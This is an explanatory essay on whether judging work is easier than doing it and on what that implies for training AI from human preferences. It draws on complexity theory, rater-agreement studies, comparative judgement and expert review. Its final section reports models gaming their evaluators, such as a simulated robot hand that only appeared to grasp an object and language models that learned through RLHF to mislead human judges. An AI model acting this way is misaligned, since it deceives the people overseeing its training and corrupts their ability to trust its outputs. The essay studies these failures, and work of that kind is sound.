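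The team also trained a model to write stories, using 25,000 popular ones from Reddit as demonstrations. Instead of running tests, they used a language model to compare each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, and kept the stories nearly as varied as people's. Training on these comparisons alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human stories.

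## Which tasks are easier to judge than to do?

Song and colleagues found that self-checking helped the largest Qwen model they tested with sudoku but hardly at all with factual questions. A judge can check a finished sudoku from the grid alone but has to compare a factual answer with information outside it. So whether judging is easier than doing depends on the task as well as the judge.

### What sudoku shows

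Solving a sudoku means filling the empty cells of a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Checking a finished grid takes 243 cell readings, nine for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. If 50 cells start out empty, there are 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A good solver rules out most of these without trying them, but the search can still be long.

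Computer scientists compare solving and checking by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Checking a sudoku with N rows takes 3N² readings, so a 25 × 25 grid takes 1,875. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as N² or N³. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is in NP, but nobody knows a method that solves every large sudoku in polynomial time. The P = NP question is whether a problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

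Some problems in the class NP have solutions that are quick to check but seem hard to find, and people sometimes take this as a sign that judging is generally easier than doing. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that a problem only belongs to NP if it has a quick check. Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some problems with quick checks are hard to solve, not how many of the things people want done have quick checks.

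The theory also describes how difficulty grows in the hardest cases, which may not be the ones people meet. Wayne, in *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, ran a sudoku through a SAT solver, a general program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. The solver ran more than 500,000 times as long on another problem with only 1.4 times as many variables, and did not finish it.

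### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program can just print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that P will halt, and halts if H predicts that P will run forever. H would be wrong about P, so no H can be right about every program.

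A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that a judge can reject whatever is hard to verify and ask again. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches high. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, so the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can send the program back without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

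Many websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to check that it is harmless. They accept a simpler format that is easier to check, even though this excludes some harmless pages.

Another reply is that a judge only has to evaluate the outputs offered. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program halts, but people mostly write programs that halt for reasons they could explain. A judge can ask for a proof that the program halts along with the program itself, and checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard.

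How easy an output is to judge can depend on what the maker provides. One commenter's example is a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes, such as 10,403 (101 × 103). Multiplying two primes is easy even when each has hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm from the product alone that a number that large is a semiprime. If the maker also supplies the two primes, a computer can quickly multiply them and check that each is prime.

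Both replies assume that judges know when they can't verify something. An unsure judge can reject the output or ask for an explanation, but a judge who is confident and wrong will accept it. Another commenter argues that this mistake is most likely when the maker is trying to fool the judge, because the maker will then look for outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

The same commenter suggests that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that if making a mistake carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. The reply is fair for careful authors, since it holds both jobs to the same standard, but it doesn't address authors who hide mistakes on purpose.

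### Fridges, chairs and outsourced code

Wentworth extended his objection to everyday goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or his fridge, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He gives the example of getting a sore neck from a screen at the wrong height. He moves his head to see the screen without thinking about it, and the pain comes too long afterward for the cause to be obvious.

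He contrasts this with what he takes to be Christiano's view, that verifying solutions is generally easy and so delegating work is generally practical. Several commenters replied that this is not Christiano's view. One, who claims to share Christiano's view, says that verification only has to be easier than generation, so a fridge's hidden faults count against the view only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter can tell that a water bottle is watertight and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, but could not make either.

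Wentworth argues that a single property can prevent delegation if it is both essential and hard to verify. His candidates for an AI system include whether it is strategically deceiving people and whether it builds another AI. Money can usually buy properties that are easy to verify, so the ones that are hard to verify become the bottleneck.

These positions are compatible because the defenders of Christiano's view compare judging with making, while Wentworth compares it with what the buyer needs. A buyer can get a far better fridge from a shop than they could build, but it may still have faults that its makers would have fixed if buyers could see them. Both sides rely mostly on examples. Wentworth says his claim is testable, but that testing it would take a great deal of in-depth research into many products.

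The defenders' comparison is more relevant to preference training, but it overstates the advantage of judging because it compares a buyer's ability to judge a fridge with the same buyer's ability to build one. But a developer collecting demonstrations can hire a fridge engineer. The rater's choices then have to improve on the engineer's work, which is much harder than improving on what the rater could have built.

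Code offers some evidence both for and against the claim that judging is easier than doing. A commenter on Wentworth's later post imagines someone building an app who outsources part of it and gets back a large chunk of C code. The buyer needs to know that the code does what they wanted and has no security holes. Formal verification can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the program.

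Another commenter finds that whether judging is easier than doing depends on the size of the task. If a colleague takes over a half-finished program and writes the next step, the commenter gets lost and would rather have done it alone. If the colleague builds a complete feature, reviewing it is much faster than building it. But it is hard to judge whether the company needed that feature until people have used it for a few months.

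It can also be easy to judge a whole but nearly impossible to judge its parts. The same discussion gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If each worker has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake, the product fails 63% of the time, and everyone can see when it does. But learning that it failed raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake only from 1% to about 1.6%. A learning algorithm given only whether each product worked would need a great many launches to identify whose mistakes caused the failures.

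### Four jobs for a judge

Some kinds of judging are much harder than others. Suppose a company is choosing between two login pages for its website.

Ranking two versions of a login feature is the least demanding job. A judge could try ten logins on each and prefer the one that fails less often. The judge doesn't have to know whether either version is good enough to use, and an occasional wrong choice does little harm if there are many comparisons.

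Finding a flaw in one version usually takes more work, because the judge has to search for it. But a single flaw is enough, and others can often confirm it quickly once it is reported. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that it is much easier to evaluate a bug that a language model has pointed out than to find it. A commenter on Wentworth's first post, who had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, reported something similar. Entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

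Certifying that the page has no flaws is much harder, because the judge has to rule out every possible flaw. If a username can be any 20 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard, there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ usernames. If 0.3% of them caused a failure, a judge who tried 1,000 at random would see no failures only 5% of the time. So if all 1,000 work, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That may be good enough for ordinary customers, but an attacker needs only one username that breaks the page and won't choose it at random.

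Reading the code has a similar limit. A reviewer who has a 90% chance of spotting each flaw, independently of the others, will find all 20 flaws in a program only 12% of the time. An AI system that points out flaws would help, but one commenter notes that fixing every reported flaw doesn't show that none remain. People can check that a reported flaw is real much more easily than they can check that there are no others.

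Complexity theory draws a similar distinction. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every large sudoku without one. A commenter compares proving that a sudoku has no solution to checking that an AI system's plan contains no hidden message, which is hard to confirm from the plan even when there is no message.

Proving that nothing better exists is the hardest kind of judging. Comparing two delivery routes with 15 stops only takes adding up the distances, but proving that a route is the shortest means ruling out about 1.3 trillion other orders, although clever methods can rule out many at once. For a login page, there is no agreed measure of "better". One example from the discussion of household goods is a test that a fridge passes if and only if it is the best one for the buyer, given the buyer's long-term values.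 Nobody can write such a test, however much computing power they have, but a buyer can choose between two fridges without one.

Ranking isn't always easier than the other jobs. If two programs look equally good but one has a hidden security hole, ranking them correctly requires finding the hole. For most pairs, though, ranking is the easiest of these jobs, and it is the only one preference training needs. This weakens Wentworth's objection as an argument against preference training, because a rater has to do far less than decide whether every program halts.

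The objection applies more strongly to using the model's work. A bank that runs a model's code needs to know that the program has no serious security holes, and knowing that it is better than most doesn't help much. A developer could use rankings to train a model that writes better code than its demonstrators and still be unable to certify any one of its programs. Training against a judge that misses certain flaws may even make those flaws more common.

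### What makes a task easy to judge

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay from 2025, lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just marked right or wrong.

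Jason Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results therefore cover few such tasks and can't show how much worse AI would have done on them.

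The properties also don't measure how much easier a task is to judge than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as long as adding them. Yet a computer can check any number of such sums almost instantly, and everyone agrees on the right answer. A developer could easily train a model on them, but not because people are better at checking sums than at adding.

Wei's most useful point is that preparation can make a task easier to judge than to do. Checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and running a program against a good set of tests is much quicker than reading it. Suppose it takes three hours to write the tests and half an hour to check one program by reading it. If the tests run in seconds, they save time from the seventh program onwards. Training may involve many thousands of programs, so the three hours hardly matter, but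 writing tests for a single program may not be worth the time.

Some preparation only moves the work to an earlier stage. Somebody has to solve the problems before writing an answer key, so a key can't be used to reward a model for solving a problem that nobody has solved. Tests are less restrictive because a programmer can check whether a list is in order without knowing a fast way to sort it, so tests can reward a method that the programmer would never have found. Preparation may also cover only some of the possible answers. In Wei's example, where the request is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones confirms many answers, but obscure ones still have to be looked up.

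Four of the tasks in the table are Wei's examples. The summary and codebase tasks show that whether judging is easier than doing depends largely on what the judge is asked to do.

| Task | Is judging easier than doing? | Which properties are weak or missing? | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku | Yes, by a wide margin | Ranking, because a grid is right or wrong | None, because the rules are the test |
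| Writing a short summary | Somewhat, for ranking two summaries | Agreement, and a close match between verdict and quality | Written criteria, or a list of points to include |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers by hand | No, they take about the same work | Speed, unless a computer does the checking | The correct total |
| Writing a factual essay | No, if every statement has to be checked | Speed, and checking many at once | A source for each statement |
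| Building a large codebase | Yes for seeing whether it works, but often not for certifying that it is secure | Speed, and a close match between tests and quality | Tests, and smaller pieces |
| Proposing a healthy diet | No, judging is far harder | Speed, and a close match between early results and lasting benefit | A long trial, which is most of the work |

Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. It takes a few seconds to propose, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. For essays, he cites Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Ranking two essays is easier than checking every statement in them, because one obvious error may be enough to decide between them. The ranking then gives little evidence about the statements the rater never checked.

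Wei gives the example of Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to build, although any layperson can quickly verify that the site is working properly. Judging the site is easy if "working properly" covers only what users can see, such as whether a photo uploads. A layperson can't see whether the site stores passwords safely or whether strangers can read private messages.

### When a program does the judging

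Automatic checkers should be the best case for judging, because they are fast and don't get tired. The strictest are proof assistants such as Lean. A mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This certifies that the proof's logic has no flaws, which people do unreliably. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the same theorem, and a computer checked all of it.

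Google's AlphaEvolve uses automatic checking to search for new solutions. Wei describes it as a very clever form of guess-and-check, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure the outer hexagon and confirm that the smaller ones fit inside without overlapping, so it can rank any two valid arrangements exactly. AlphaEvolve can keep proposing arrangements and building on the best ones. Wei points out that when the aim is to solve one valuable problem, it doesn't matter if a model does well only on the problems it practised, which is something developers usually worry about.

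AlphaEvolve only needs to rank arrangements to find one that beats anything people have produced. Showing that this arrangement is the best possible would require a proof, which the check doesn't provide. AlphaEvolve is therefore a clear example of judgement leading to better work than any demonstration, although the judgement comes from a formula for size rather than a person's opinion.

Even a perfect checker checks only what people have specified. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Wayne gives the example of a proof that a program sorts a list correctly when the customer wanted an app for ordering soup. He doesn't think this makes formal proof useless, since developers can find out what the customer wants before proving anything, and can safely assume from the start that nobody wants software that crashes or has security holes. But someone still has to decide what counts as a security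 hole, and the proof covers only the holes they thought of.

Tests are less reliable than proofs because they try only some of the possible inputs and can themselves be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming problems used to measure how well models write code, and found many faulty tests. People had selected the problems in both sets, and developers had relied on the sets as objective measures.

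Tests can go wrong by rejecting correct programs or by accepting incorrect ones. If they reject half of all correct programs at random, training is slower but still favours correct programs. Tests do more harm when they check for something the problem statement doesn't include, such as the exact wording of an error message. A correct program then passes only if the model happens to guess the wording, so training rewards the model for guessing it.

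Tests that accept some incorrect programs do more damage as problems get harder. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If a model writes a correct program half the time, 95% of the programs that pass are correct. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, 17% of those that pass are correct, so training mostly rewards incorrect programs. Writing more programs and keeping one that passes doesn't improve this percentage. A developer would need better tests, or someone able to tell which of the passing programs work.

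## How well do people judge work they could not produce?

When tests can't show which programs work, developers need people to judge them. It is hard to measure how often people judge correctly because most tasks that need a human judge have no answer key, so researchers usually measure how often raters agree with one another.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and their labellers agreed with them on 77%. Two raters who choose at random agree half the time. If two raters are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

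$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

One solution is p = 0.84, so each rater could be right 84% of the time. The other is p = 0.16, because two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often.

The 84% estimate also depends on every pair being equally hard. In practice, raters tend to make mistakes on the same close pairs, so both are wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. In the earlier bell-curve model, where most mistakes involve outputs of similar quality, 73% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%.

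Both figures assume that the raters have nothing in common except some ability to see which output is better. If both instead always prefer the longer summary, they will agree every time but be right only as often as the longer summary is better.

A result from the summarisation study suggests that much of the disagreement was random. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and they agreed with the researchers equally often on pairs that several people had judged. If each labeller and researcher was right 83% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote of three labellers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs. In the study, the majority vote agreed with a researcher on 77% of pairs.

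This calculation can't detect a bias that labellers and researchers share, and the team's procedures encouraged labellers to share the researchers' views. The researchers kept labellers who agreed with them often enough, gave them regular feedback and fired the lowest performers. This was reasonable because the team had defined a good summary by its own judgement, but it means the 77% measures how well labellers learned the researchers' standard, including any tendency to overlook certain flaws.

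Agreement also depends on which summaries are compared. It was about 85% when the most proficient labellers compared an imitation model's summary with the poster's own, and about 65% when the least proficient compared two summaries from the same feedback-trained model. As training makes a model's outputs more alike, raters see more of these harder pairs.

Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can correct a mistake, such as when one person points out a detail the other missed. It can also lead someone to give in, so the higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy.

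### What a judgement costs

Contractors working for Nakano and colleagues took about 15 minutes to research and write an answer, and about 10 minutes to compare two answers. The time saved is modest for a task in which judging is supposed to be much easier than doing.

Comparing answers was slow because the full procedure had a contractor read each answer and its references, rate how trustworthy the references were, and mark how well they supported each claim. The contractor then compared the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. Much of this was optional for most comparisons. Even the full procedure checked only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, because the team thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective. Checking whether the claims were true could easily have taken longer than writing the answer.

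The earlier estimate for the web-research study compared equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, but with these times we can compare equal hours. The comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,700 hours, enough time to write about 10,700 more demonstrations. If the same trend held, an imitation model trained on the larger set would have beaten the original one about 55% of the time, slightly below the 58% achieved with reinforcement learning.

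The saving was larger for the professional tasks in *GDPval*. Experts estimated that these took an average of 404 minutes to do, worth $361 at typical wages. Monitoring software recorded 109 minutes for reviewing the work, worth $86. The ratio of nearly four to one is approximate because it compares an estimate with a measurement.

A reviewer who rejects the work still has to do the task. If an expert tries a model once, and its work is good enough with probability w, the expected time in minutes is

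$$109 + (1-w) \times 404$$

plus the few minutes the model takes. This beats doing the task alone only if w is above 27%. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, so using it would raise the average time to more than 460 minutes. With GPT-5, at 39%, the time would fall to about 360 minutes. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises work that is good enough, and it leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that slips through.

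### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Developers could ask raters to score each output, which would seem to provide more information than a comparison. The case for comparing goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed his law of comparative judgment in 1927. In a common version of his model, each item has a true quality w, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ affects each comparison:

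$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If A's lead over B equals σ, a rater prefers A 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models produces a curve with almost the same shape.

Schools have used comparisons to assess essays, partly because teachers differ in how strictly they mark. Suppose a strict teacher would give two essays 58 and 52, and a lenient one would give them 71 and 65. If the strict teacher marks the better essay and the lenient one marks the other, the worse essay gets the higher mark, 65 to 58. Either teacher would have picked the better essay if asked to compare the two. Van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues write in *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* that differences in severity are "not at play"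 in such comparisons. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) describe another approach, in which raters compare each text with a few examples of known quality.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested both methods on seven tasks. For each task, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each person to score items or compare pairs of them. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which item in a pair had the higher score.

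| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
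| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often people disagreed. Comparing was faster than scoring and produced fewer errors or disagreements in every task. If people compared two things by scoring each and picking the higher score, asking for scores should have worked about as well. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way.

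Comparing did not make every task easy. When asked which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes, people chose the wrong one 40% of the time, although everything they needed was on the screen. Finding every mistake in two paragraphs takes patience as well as knowledge of spelling.

A lower error rate doesn't settle which method is better, because a score from 0 to 100 contains more information than a choice between two items. Suppose raters give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of σ_c. Each item then receives n/d scores, and the average squared error in its estimated quality is

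$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

Shah's team proved that the error from comparisons is also proportional to d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise in the comparisons and the spread of quality. The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the noise, not the amount of data. A follow-up analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), also treats the noise in scores and in comparisons as separate quantities to measure. In the 2014 paper, Shah's team recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

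Comparisons can also be too clear-cut to be informative. If every rater prefers A to B, the votes don't show how much they prefer it. The same weakness held back the Atari agent in Seaquest.

Comparing also doesn't ensure that raters reward the right qualities. Steedle and Ferrara (2016) used comparisons to rank argumentative essays by American high school students. The ranking was consistent, with a reliability of about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its correlation with marks given under a written scheme was only about 0.66. Other studies of school essays have found correlations of 0.90 or higher, so the extent to which the two methods reward the same things varies between studies.

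### Does judging take the same skill as doing?

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning make the best-known argument against the asymmetry in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argue that the skills needed to do something well are often the ones needed to recognise when it is done well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to notice when others do.

Kruger and Dunning concluded that students who did badly on tests of grammar, logic and humour lacked the skill to see how badly they had done. Their main evidence is that these students greatly overrated themselves. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

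Critics reply that this pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose every student guesses the 62nd percentile. Students in the bottom quarter average about the 12th percentile by definition, so they overrate themselves by about 50 points on average. Those in the top quarter average about the 88th, so they underrate themselves by about 26. Krueger and Mueller (2002) attributed the pattern to a general tendency to rate oneself above average, combined with regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores on one measure tend to score closer to the average on another. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

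The dispute is about whether people can rate themselves, whereas a rater in preference training compares work by other people or models. In a smaller experiment closer to this task, Kruger and Dunning asked students who had done well or badly on the grammar test to grade other students' tests. The weak students' grades matched the true scores less closely than the strong students' did. The statistical criticism doesn't explain this result, since nobody was rating themselves.

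The study is still weak evidence against preference training. Only a few dozen students took part, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical is close to a yes-or-no question. Leike and colleagues expected judging an answer to such a question to take the same knowledge as answering it. Preference training can also use weaker graders, because the average of several weak graders can match one strong grader if the weak ones don't make the same mistakes.

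### When lay readers and experts disagree

Lay readers sometimes do make the same mistakes. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery showed non-experts poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, which is slightly but reliably worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

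Adding more readers like these would not correct the error, because they share the habit that causes it. They misjudged the poems' source, but it is less clear that they misjudged the quality. A reader who enjoys a simple poem more than a difficult one has not made a factual mistake. Training on such readers' choices would produce poems that more people enjoy, but it would be a poor way to surpass the poets by the standards of people who study poetry.

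Identifying who wrote a text is a different task from ranking two texts, so people who fail at the first may still manage the second. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked non-experts whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or by GPT-3. Untrained readers did no better than chance, and quick training raised their accuracy to 55% at most. These readers might still have been able to say which of two recipes was easier to follow. But they could not have reliably rewarded any quality that only the human texts had, because noticing it would have revealed the source.

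The study of fiction in the style of award-winning authors offers direct evidence on quality. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the expert writers' passages, while general readers gave mixed results. A developer training a model on general readers' choices then would have had little sign that experts considered the human passages better. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI passages, so the gap between lay and expert taste can depend on the work they are judging.

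### Experts judging work in their own field

Experts also disagree with one another. The industry professionals who graded *GDPval* could see the task and its reference files, and usually spent more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed 70.8% of the time.

This figure is not directly comparable with the 73% from the summarisation study, because *GDPval* allowed ties. It scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measures agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, their agreement is 0.5. Two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would average 56% agreement.

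Graders agreed most often on the weakest models, whose work they could more easily distinguish from a professional's. Some of this agreement could arise without any skill. Ignoring ties, two graders who each chose the professional's work 87.5% of the time without looking at either piece would agree on 78% of comparisons. High agreement on a weak model's work is therefore poor evidence that graders could rank two strong pieces of work.

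OpenAI also showed experts a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred the model's work. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time overall. It agreed less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges with much deeper knowledge of the question. They gave AI agents the central research question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and were confident in both scores.

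One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, failed, and argued that no such method could work. The reviewer called this a "huge leap". Someone who had spent months on the question would know how many options remained, but a reader new to it might have found the negative result convincing.

These reviewers were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But others can easily check several of the faults, such as hand-picked data and papers that ran over the page limit.

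The study shows that people who have done the work can judge it, but not how much worse other researchers would have been, since nobody asked them to review the same papers. AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers deserved rejection, so the AI reviewers may have recognised poor work or may simply reject everything. Giving them the original papers as well would have helped to show which.

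Ordinary expert review is much noisier. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of decisions.

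The committees were therefore better than a lottery, but not by much, even though many of their members write such papers themselves. Conferences often assign papers to reviewers who don't know the topic well, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to check every line. Accepting or rejecting a paper also requires a fixed standard, so the decision depends on how strict each reviewer is, a problem that comparisons avoid.

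### Which raters rank well?

Knowing the task helps raters, but they may not need to be better at it than the people they judge. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues) combined 49 assessments in which people ranked work by comparing pairs. Rankings by experts and by peers were more likely than rankings by novices to reach the point where further comparisons barely improved reliability. Peers are typically students judging one another's work, so on average they are about as good at the task as the people they judge. However, reliability measures only how consistent the rankings are, and peers could consistently reward the wrong thing.

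Experience with the kind of output being judged also matters. Brief training hardly helped Clark's readers recognise GPT-3's writing. But Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use language models for writing were very good at recognising AI text without special training. The majority vote of five such people misclassified only one of 300 articles. A rater who has seen thousands of a model's outputs may also learn to notice habits that impress a newcomer.

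The rating procedure can make up for some of the raters' lack of skill. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they took each summary to mean before showing them the Reddit post. A labeller who has already read the post can fill in what a vague summary leaves out, and may not notice that other readers couldn't. In the web-research study, references let contractors check claims on subjects they knew little about.

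Labellers' confidence and their agreement with colleagues are weaker guides to which judgements to keep. In the summarisation study, comparisons that labellers felt unsure about were less useful for training the reward model, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the others didn't help either. The labellers had all passed a test of speed and agreement beforehand, so the finding doesn't show that screening is unnecessary.

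A more direct test is to give raters pairs with a known answer. Shah's team recommends this for choosing between scores and comparisons. The pairs have to differ in the quality that matters. For example, a developer who wants raters to notice security holes could plant some in otherwise good programs and see which raters find them.

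## What does training do when raters cannot tell good from bad?

Training on raters' choices can make a model's code less secure even if the raters miss every security hole that a developer plants. The raters still prefer some programs to others, and if the programs they prefer tend to have more holes, training will make holes more common.

### Visible and hidden quality

Suppose the quality Q of an output has a visible part V, which the rater can judge, and a hidden part H, which the rater can't judge in the time and with the knowledge available. In an answer about a drug's side effects, a layperson can see whether the writing is clear and specific, but not whether the trial it cites ever took place. Write

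$$Q = V + H, \qquad H = cV + e$$

Here c is the average change in hidden quality for each unit of visible quality, and e is the rest of hidden quality, which is unrelated to V. If V follows the same bell curve as before and the rater judges it perfectly, best-of-16 raises V by 1.77. Hidden quality then changes by 1.77c on average, and total quality by 1.77(1 + c). The last column of the table assumes e has a standard deviation of 0.5.

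| c | Change in visible quality | Change in hidden quality | Change in total quality | Pairs on which the rater picks the better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 | 85% |
| −0.5 | +1.77 | −0.88 | +0.88 | 75% |
| −1.5 | +1.77 | −2.65 | −0.88 | 25% |

Approval rises by the same amount in every row. In the last row, choosing at random would be better than using the rater, and the loss grows with more samples, reaching 1.17 with 64.

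Hidden quality can also improve without anyone rating it. People who write clearly may also check their facts, which makes c positive. But c is negative when what makes an output look better also makes it worse, as when a writer invents a precise figure to make an answer look well researched.

The value of c may also change during training. Suppose it starts at 0.5, because clear answers tend to be accurate, and falls by 1 for each unit of visible gain, because the honest ways of pleasing the rater run out first. After a visible gain of v, total quality has changed by

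$$\int_0^v (1 + 0.5 - u)\,du = 1.5v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

It peaks at about 1.13 when v is 1.5, returns to zero when v is 3, and keeps falling after that, while the rater sees steady improvement throughout.

### People who accepted more wrong answers

In the simplest real case, a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. Evaluators could see whether the hand covered the object, but the camera view gave them little sense of depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge distances.

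*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in text. The study used two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

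For the reading task, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from general preferences between chatbots' answers. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. Participants in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the team instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

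| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
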